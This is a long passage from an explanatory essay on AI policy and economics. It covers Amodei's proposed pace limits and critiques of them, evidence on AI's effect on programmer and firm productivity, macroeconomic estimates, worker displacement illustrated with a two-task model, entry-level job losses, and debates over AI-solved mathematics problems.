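Unlike Jones's planner, who decides for the whole world, a company decides only for itself. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stopped alone would delay the danger by a few months at most. It would also lose customers and therefore much of its influence over other companies. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from competitors and investors. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

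A law could bind every American company, but not Chinese ones. Amodei therefore opposes a full pause, which he thinks could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He believes the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that export controls on chips can help preserve it. An agreement with China would make slowing down safer, but President Trump has rejected calls for one (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026). However, the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

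At home, Trump has preferred voluntary promises. In September, technology companies signed a White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By early December, Congress had passed no law in response to Amodei's appeals.

### Who would benefit from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Audits and evaluators cost about the same for large and small companies. Sacks argues that Anthropic can spread that cost over enormous sales, while the many firms that adapt small models for business customers can't.

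Dave Karpf, a scholar of politics and technology, distrusts Amodei for almost the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the company winning the race should help decide how fast the race goes. Karpf's summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks obey supervisors for fear of serious government penalties. That was a good objection to the voluntary scheme of September, but the law proposed in November would partly meet it by letting the government block a model.

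Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good practices will lead the others to improve theirs. Mowshowitz replies that such a company also makes the others race harder towards superintelligence.

Sacks's objection is weaker if the law covers only frontier models, as Amodei intends, because most start-ups don't build them. But in two years a small firm may be able to afford to build a model that only the largest companies can build today, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. If the capability itself is dangerous, legislators will eventually have to extend the rules to smaller firms, imposing the burden Sacks describes, or rely on defences being ready by then.

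## Whether capability gains have shown up in output and welfare

If more capable AI is good by default, the rapid progress since 2022 should already have made people more productive and better off. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead expect large gains on single tasks and much smaller ones for whole firms and economies. Software is the best place to look first, because AI has spread quickly there and programmers leave a record of almost everything they do.

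### Programmers' speed

In a well-known trial run by the research organisation METR from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer over tasks when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 per cent (METR, 2026). The 16 developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, so people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. The trial was small, and the tools are now long out of date.

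METR began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before needed 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers needed 4 per cent less, though either difference could be due to chance. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

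TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks were mostly of that kind, the true average speed-up is higher than the trial's estimate.

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those who used the more capable Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. But the task had an easily measured goal, and because nobody worked without AI, the pilot can't show how much either model helped.

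### A company that ordered its developers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44.

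To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. They estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Output rose by only about 12 per cent when developers first adopted AI, and the rest of that gain came as they used it more. The increase beyond 1.5 times reached everyone at once in early 2026 and may have come from better models or something else, so the full effect of AI could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.1 times.

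Even the lower figure is uncertain, because the company didn't assign AI at random and productive developers may use it more. Two other statistical methods give a gain of only 14 to 18 per cent, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

People with a target may also be tempted to cheat, such as by splitting one change into two. The developers don't seem to have done this, since the median change grew from 35 lines of code to 61. They did create more work for the colleagues who check new code, because the company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but this measure doesn't count faults that take months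 to appear.

The company paid for unlimited AI use and had a lot of new code, where AI helped most, so He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. They counted changes to code, so their results don't show whether customers got a better product.

### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor took their figures on code and releases from this study. The table shows the effect of adopting all the tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

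| Stage | Output as a multiple of what it would have been without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers produced more with more capable tools. Autocomplete alone raised the number of commits by 40 per cent, and agents brought the total increase to 180 per cent. But releases rose by only 30 per cent, and the benefit to users may be smaller still. Demirer and colleagues checked four software download platforms, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen on most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen on any, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

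Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them yet. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where some of the benefit may lie. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, so some may have adopted it just as they were starting a busy project.

### How a bottleneck absorbs the gain

Suppose a team writes 10 code changes a week and its reviewers can check 13, so the team releases all 10. AI then lets the programmers write 28 changes a week, an increase of 180 per cent. The reviewers can still check 13, so releases rise by 30 per cent and 15 unchecked changes pile up every week. If a better model let the programmers write 100 changes a week, the team would still release 13.

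Most bottlenecks are less rigid than this, because plentiful code can make up for some of the missing human effort. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *A* and people put in the same effort as before, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

[*θ* · *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how much the next stage depends on code, so that 1 per cent more code initially adds *θ* per cent to that stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily code can replace human effort. They estimate *σ* at 0.25, a low value that implies *ρ* = −3. If *θ* is one half, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent.

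The formula holds human effort fixed, but firms can reassign programmers to reviewing or let AI do more of the checking. He's company did the latter, and its output kept rising. A bottleneck is therefore likely to cause delay and reorganisation, but it need not limit output forever.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared early adopters of AI with later ones, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Coding agents raised the amount of code by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure, but the number of tasks and projects that firms completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code. The study measures adoption by whole firms, including employees who hardly used the tools, so it probably understates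 the effect on people who used them heavily.

AI companies' own research may be an exception. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The output in this case is also more capable AI, which doesn't benefit anyone by itself.

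### Scientists' time and untested ideas

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, data on more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu).

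The backlog is consistent with a bottleneck in testing, because AI speeds up thinking of ideas more than testing them. Hall emphasises in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped researchers less in the laboratory. A long list of ideas can still be useful if it lets scientists test only the most promising ones. The survey doesn't establish whether this happens, although the scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions and a lot of time spent checking AI's output.

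The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and METR's first trial shows how unreliable such estimates can be. Many of the researchers behind the study work for Google, which sells AI to scientists. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI led to more discoveries.

OpenAI has published similar research with similar limits. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Of those who answered a survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who sign up for an AI service are likely to be optimistic about it.

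Faster individual work may narrow science as a whole. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* that AI helps the careers of scientists who use it, while research concentrates on fewer topics. If many researchers turn to the same well-studied problems because AI works best on them, each can publish more while other questions go unexamined.

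Mathematics has gained more directly, because proofs need no laboratory and a computer can check many of them. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), mentions the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Greater capability has clearly increased output in this field, but people outside mathematics will benefit only if engineers and scientists find a use for the results.

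### Students' learning

Andreessen promised every child an infinitely patient tutor. Simply comparing students who use AI with students who don't can't show whether AI helps them learn, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, keen students may use AI more and also get better marks, even if AI teaches them nothing.

Learning also differs from software because a student's output can improve without the student benefiting. A working program is useful even if AI wrote it, but teachers assign essays for the practice, which students miss when AI writes the essay for them. A more capable model writes a better essay and could also explain the subject better, so its effect depends on which of these the student asks for and the teacher allows.

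### Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66 per cent

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", a paper he circulated in 2024, Acemoglu calculated what the early evidence on single tasks implied for the whole American economy. He wanted to know how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. For small changes, a result called Hulten's theorem gives a simple answer:

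gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu began with an estimate that AI could help with or take over about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks. A separate study of computer vision suggested that this would be profitable within ten years for about 23 per cent of such tasks. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He then averaged the results of two experiments with language models, one on writing and one in customer service, to get a 27 per cent saving in labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the saving in total cost was about 14.4 per cent. The gain is therefore 4.6 per cent of 14.4 per cent, or 0.66 per cent over ten years, which is less than 0.07 per cent a year. He thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for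 harder ones reduced his estimate to about 0.53 per cent.

Progress since then has made most of the inputs outdated. The 27 per cent comes from chatbots and writing aids that, unlike today's agents, couldn't carry out a long task alone. The 20 per cent reflects what researchers thought language models could help with in 2023. The 23 per cent is based on the cost of building a separate vision system for each job, whereas one general model can now do many jobs. Such models are also getting cheaper to run. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year.

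The result is very sensitive to these numbers. If AI could affect 40 per cent of tasks, were profitable to use in half of those, and cut the total cost of that half by 30 per cent, the gain would be 6 per cent over ten years, about nine times Acemoglu's figure. These inputs are illustrative, but no longer far-fetched.

The formula can understate or overstate the gains from AI. It counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which Amodei and Altman expect to be the main benefit. But it also relies on a theorem about small changes, which can overstate the effect of large ones when other stages of the work don't speed up. In the software team example, only the first few extra changes each week had any value.

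### The American economy in 2026

So far, AI has affected the American economy mostly through spending on data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that this spending has raised GDP, the total value of what a country produces, by about 0.3 per cent. Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one without the boom.

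Data-centre spending has added little to American GDP because most of the equipment comes from abroad. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their computers was above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which don't count towards GDP. The boom in AI companies' share prices also encouraged people to spend more, and the two effects together raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent. Much of this gain would disappear if share prices fell back.

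Furman warns that this is only one model. In *What If?*, on his website, he adds that the model tends to show small responses, partly because its builders estimated it from calmer times. His figures also don't measure whether AI is useful. Building a data centre adds to GDP in the same way whether its computers are later used to cure diseases or stand idle.

Living standards depend more on whether AI has made workers more productive. Furman sees signs that it has, but calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his estimate. In July he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total to the growth of output per hour since 2019. If so, gains of roughly the size that Acemoglu forecast for a decade may be arriving much sooner. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because output per hour also rises when firms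 buy more equipment.

Other economists disagree about whether there has been any gain. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the optimistic view, which cites a doubling of productivity growth in 2025. Carollo and colleagues think that AI's effect on national productivity has been small and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that the growth of 2024 and 2025 was not driven by total factor productivity, which by his calculation had since fallen.

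Optimists explain the weak figures with the "J-curve". When a firm adopts a major technology, it first spends time and money learning to use it, so its measured productivity falls before it rises. Furman thinks some firms are at this stage, most have yet to use AI seriously, and perhaps a tenth have worked out how to gain a lot from it. He expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year, far below the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Electrification followed a similar path, but a technology that never does much for productivity can look the same in its early years, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the figures for 2026. If the firms that adopted AI first are still no more productive in several years, the J-curve will be hard to defend.

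### Benefits and costs that GDP misses

GDP adds up what people pay, so it can leave out benefits that cost them nothing. Suppose a family replaces a $50 tutoring session with a free chatbot that teaches just as well. If the family spends the $50 on something else, GDP stays the same, but the family now has both the lesson and the other purchase. Economists can estimate such benefits by asking how much people would need to be paid to give up a service. Someone who would need at least $30 a month to give up a free chatbot gains about $30 a month from it.

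Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, uses the internet as a precedent. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that its effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. Later research found large gains to consumers from online shopping and fast home connections. This is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of early figures, but each new technology needs its own evidence. Demirer and colleagues looked for similar hidden gains from new apps, such as people finding niche apps that suited them better, and found little evidence of them.

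The AI boom has also left some people who don't use AI worse off, because they pay more for products such as laptops. The New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that demand from AI companies has pushed up prices for two years, and that the increases are now reaching consumer electronics. Acemoglu adds that some AI products could raise GDP while harming the people who use them.

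Medical gains are the hardest to see in GDP, which mostly measures spending on treatment rather than how well patients do. In the Kenyan trial, the model cost about $40 per thousand patients. If it prevented five treatment failures per thousand, GDP would rise by at most $40, and could fall because those five patients no longer needed further treatment. A cheap cure for a common cancer could reduce health spending while giving each patient ten more years of life. At the $250,000 a year that Jones uses in his model, those years would be worth $2.5 million to each patient.

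A benefit that is missing from GDP should still show up when researchers measure it directly. In medicine they can count deaths, recoveries and waiting times, but neither the Kenyan trial nor the English X-ray trial found a clear benefit to patients.

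## Frontier performance or routine office work as the goal

If stronger models have so far done little for national output, developers may be aiming at the wrong thing. The leading companies compete for the highest possible performance, such as a model that can solve an open problem in mathematics. They could instead focus on automating routine cognitive work cheaply and reliably, including data entry, form processing, scheduling and standard correspondence. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, points out that a lot of useful work only needs a model that is good enough, applied many thousands of times, for instance to read every scientific paper on a topic.

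Automating office work could be harder on office workers than pursuing frontier performance, even though it sounds like the more modest aim. The effect on them depends mainly on how much cheaper the machine is than they are, and on whether they can find other work.

### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish three ways technology changes the demand for workers. When software takes over a company's payroll, the payroll clerks lose that work, which is the displacement effect. The productivity effect occurs because the software also lowers the company's costs. Its products get cheaper, customers buy more of them or spend the savings elsewhere, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks for people, such as programming computers. Only displacement reduces the demand for workers, so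 workers do well if the other two effects outweigh it.

Suppose a company pays a clerk $5 to process an invoice. If software costs $5.10 per invoice, the company won't buy it and the clerk will stay. Software that costs $4.90 displaces the clerk, and so does software that costs 5 cents. But the $4.90 software saves only 10 cents per invoice, which creates almost no new demand for anyone's work, while the 5-cent software saves $4.95. The $4.90 software is so-so automation, the worst case for workers because it is just good enough to take their jobs.

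In *Automation*, a review of the research, Restrepo (2023) concludes that automation can lower displaced workers' real wages if they can't move to other tasks and the productivity gains are modest. Firms that automate often grow and hire more people than their competitors do, which is commonly seen as reassuring. Restrepo warns that these firms may be taking business from their competitors, so their growth doesn't show what happens to employment overall.

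In *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) estimated these effects in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, race and whether they were born abroad. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person by 8.2 per cent. When a group gained 10 per cent more new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5 per cent and its hours by 26 per cent. These estimates compare groups with one another, so they can't show whether cheaper goods left even the losing groups better off than they would otherwise have been.

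In *Reframing AI* (Institute for the Future of Work, 2023), Acemoglu wrote that firms were mostly using AI for simple clerical tasks, which disrupted jobs for small gains in productivity. He wanted developers to aim for useful machines rather than intelligent ones, and gave the pocket calculator as an example. It isn't intelligent, but it saves time and lets people do more sophisticated work. A calculator also automates a routine task, so his objection is to automating routine work for small gains in productivity, not to automating it at all.

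### Why workers might want a much better machine

In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, March 2026), the economist Benjamin Jones estimates that a person needs about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers. His smartphone can do 500 billion such multiplications in that time, and running it costs about one five-thousandth of the median wage. Computers have taken over much clerical work, yet American businesses spend only about 4 per cent of GDP on computer equipment and software, because each calculation costs almost nothing.

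As machines make some things cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on things machines still do badly, such as restaurant meals and nursing. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. For example, a combine harvester can process a million pounds of corn in eight hours, and corn now costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops, all of which still need many people.

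Jones concludes that if AI is going to beat people at a task, they should "hope it beats us by a mile". His main historical evidence is farming, which employed 80 to 90 per cent of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs less than 2 per cent today, while real income per worker has risen about 25-fold. Computers fit his conclusion less well, because labour's share of American income fell between 1981 and 2016 even though computers became vastly cheaper.

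Jones adds three caveats to his argument. One is the so-so case, in which a machine only slightly better than people takes their jobs without lowering prices much. He thinks this usually won't happen with AI, because computers are fast and electricity costs less than wages. The others are that displaced workers may not find other work, and that machines may one day do everything.

### An illustration with two tasks

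In this example with invented numbers, each unit of a product takes one hour of task A and one hour of task B. A hundred workers who each work for an hour can make 50 units, so if they share the output equally, each earns 0.50 units. Then someone builds a machine that can do an hour's worth of task A at a cost of *c* units. Firms will buy it if *c* is less than 0.50, because that is what an hour of a worker's time costs them.

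If all the workers can move to task B, they make 100 units and the machine costs 100*c*, which leaves 1 − *c* for each worker. When *c* is 0.49, each earns 0.51, 2 per cent more than before. When *c* is 0.05, each earns 0.95, almost twice the old wage.

Now suppose that 50 of the workers are specialists who can do only task A. No firm will pay them more than the machine costs, so they earn *c*, and the other 50 earn 1 − *c*. The poor machine lowers the specialists' pay from 0.50 to 0.49, and the good machine lowers it to 0.05. The specialists are therefore better off with the poor machine than with the good one, and best off if the machine doesn't work.

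Most real cases lie somewhere between. If *m* of the 50 specialists can move, the workers' total pay is 50 + *m*(1 − 2*c*).

| Specialists who can move to task B | Workers' total pay when *c* = 0.49 | Workers' total pay when *c* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 7 | 50.1 | 56.3 |
| 25 | 50.5 | 72.5 |
| 50 | 51 | 95 |

If no specialists can move to task B, even the good machine only transfers income from them to the other workers. It adds nothing to the total, because the 50 people doing task B still can't make more than 50 units. If 25 specialists can move, a tax of 0.15 on each of the 75 people then doing task B would bring the 25 remaining specialists back up to 0.50 and leave everyone else with 0.80. Each specialist who moves adds 0.90 units to total pay with the good machine but only 0.02 with the poor one, so retraining is worth 45 times as much with the good machine.

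The example also explains an apparent contradiction. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation always lowers labour's share of income in the industry that adopts it, while Jones expects that share to rise as machines improve. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe what happens when a machine takes over a task, and Jones describes what happens as it gets better at that task. In the example, if everyone can move, the workers' share falls from 100 per cent to 51 when the poor machine arrives, then rises to 95 as the machine gets cheaper.

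Jones's result depends on the product needing both tasks. If firms could substitute large amounts of cheap task A for task B, a growing share of income would go to machines as they improved. The result also depends on customers wanting twice as much of the product, and on competition among the machine's makers. A single maker could charge 0.49 even if the machine cost only 0.05 to run, and workers would then fare no better than under so-so automation.

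### Whether displaced workers can move

*Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how quickly employers adopt automation. All of these workers have some route into a growing occupation, but only about one in seven could move into one with little or no retraining. Office and administrative support is among the main declining groups, and more than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two fifths of jobs. The growing jobs are mostly better paid, but about 85 per cent of them require a credential.

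One in seven corresponds roughly to the second row of the table. In that row, even the good machine raises workers' total pay by only an eighth, and 43 of the 50 specialists are much worse off. If workers had time to retrain and someone paid for it, the economy would move further down the table.

Jones gives the Captain Swing riots of 1830 as an example of what can go wrong. Threshing machines had spread quickly through the English countryside and taken away the farm labourers' main winter work. The labourers smashed machines, burned buildings and threatened landowners. Many had already lost the use of common land, and they couldn't vote. There were few or no riots in areas with plenty of other jobs. Most of the 25-fold rise in incomes that Jones cites came long after these labourers had died.

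His last caveat is that machines might become able to do every task, leaving nobody a task B to move to. He thinks this is still far off, partly because people will want other people to do some things for them. If it happened, nearly all income would go to the owners of the machines. He suggests workers might still buy more than before, because a shoemaker whose shoes sold for very little would also find everything else cheap. Barnett's warning about land and energy is a good reason to doubt this, since machines can't make land cheap and would compete for energy. Jones expects politics to settle who gets what, as it did after the riots, which added to the pressure for the Great Reform Act of 1832. That law began to extend the vote to the middle class, but labourers had to wait much longer.

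### Employment in routine office work

In the writing and customer-service experiments behind Acemoglu's productivity forecast, AI saved an average of 27 per cent of labour costs. If a machine did task A alone at that discount, *c* would be 0.365, and workers would earn 0.635, provided they could all move. That would be well above the so-so level but far below what Jones hopes for. Today's agents may save more, but even a very cheap one might not replace all service staff because, as Restrepo notes, some customers prefer to deal with a person.

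Young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI may already be losing out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly pay records up to September 2025 from ADP, America's largest payroll software provider. In the most exposed occupations, such as software engineering and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated where AI automates tasks, and the results were similar when the researchers excluded technology firms.

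Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so a general downturn at firms that employ many young programmers can't explain the result. Their method can't exclude every other cause, though. A firm that hired too many juniors during the pandemic might stop hiring juniors in particular, whether or not it used AI. The researchers also found that employers mostly adjusted headcount rather than pay. Many young people seem never to get hired in these occupations, unlike the specialists in the two-task example, who keep their jobs but earn less.

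A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US describes a similar pattern across office work. According to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use a lot of AI, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

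The 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment and an extended trend line, so it includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a huge pandemic hiring boom. The timing also suggests that AI did not cause the whole gap. The decline began less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, and more than a year later people were still using generative AI for only a small share of their working hours. AI is a more plausible cause of the recent drop in entry-level jobs, because that drop is concentrated in the industries that use AI most.

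*AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) concludes that AI is so far changing work faster than employment, and that broad measures don't show mass unemployment. Still, some companies say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Jones mentions Jack Dorsey's firm Block, which announced in February that it would shrink from 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools had reduced the number it needed. A company cutting costs for other reasons also has an incentive to cite AI.

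A shortage of entry-level jobs may do more lasting damage than we would expect from the numbers, because people often learn the harder parts of a profession while doing the routine parts. If software takes over the routine work, firms may save money for years before they notice that nobody is learning the harder work. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants governments to keep employment high instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he proposes spending revenue from AI's productivity gains on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Machines still do most of this work badly, so he is in effect proposing to pay for more of the harder work.

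### What the best models can do for mathematics

Cheap clerical software, in any quantity, could not have produced the main mathematical results of 2026. In early September an AI system solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. The mathematician Timothy Gowers leads a Cambridge group that had tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. He now says that language models can clearly prove such theorems without the group's insights, and that the group was surprised by how quickly this happened.

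About a week after the Millennium result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to what AI companies were doing (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). One of them, Terence Tao, posted their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), on his blog. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They think the companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

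Until recently, a mathematician could solve a famous problem only by finding new ideas, which others then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. A solution was therefore good evidence that understanding had grown. An AI company can now hurriedly announce a solution without isolating the new methods or citing the earlier work it relied on, so people may understand little more than before. The medallists also fear for students, who develop their abilities by working on problems, and they expect other professions to face the same difficulty. They think AI could speed up real understanding, but that whether it helps or harms the field will depend largely on the people who control it.

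In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers of whole numbers. He later understood that topic much better than if a teacher had told him about it. He declined to sign the letter because mathematicians have different goals. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, want understanding largely because it helps them solve problems, so they see a solved problem as more than a proxy for understanding.

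*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, contains two further replies. Timothy Nguyen, who works for Google DeepMind and so has a stake in the matter, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He compares solving famous problems with finding longitude at sea, which once took exceptional skill and which satellites now do for everyone. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but finds the complaint strange coming from mathematicians, because their own institutions have long hired and promoted people for producing papers, which AI now does very efficiently.

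Nguyen's comparison works well for sailors, who need to know where they are and don't care how. An engineer who needs to know whether a method is safe can likewise use a proof that nobody finds illuminating, and a patient can benefit from a drug that nobody fully understands. The medallists' objection is strongest when the main benefit of a result is what people learn by finding it. Much of pure mathematics is like that for decades, until someone finds a use for it. Even there, a chance discovery can be worth more than the answer. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, makes a similar point about libraries, where people looking for one book would often find a better one on the same shelf. Searching online has largely ended that, and most people have accepted the trade-off.

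Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that if a proof no longer shows that anyone has understood something, universities should give new explanations of why an idea arises the kind of credit they once gave new proofs. In terms of the two-task example, Sanderson wants universities to reward explaining now that AI has made proving easy. This would work for as long as people remain better at explaining than AI, and the medallists give no strong reason to expect that a model that can find a proof will never learn to explain it well.

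### How quickly frontier ability becomes cheap

The choice between the two aims matters less because frontier ability quickly gets cheaper. The research group Epoch AI has measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that this cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75 per cent of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of AI has fallen four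 times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

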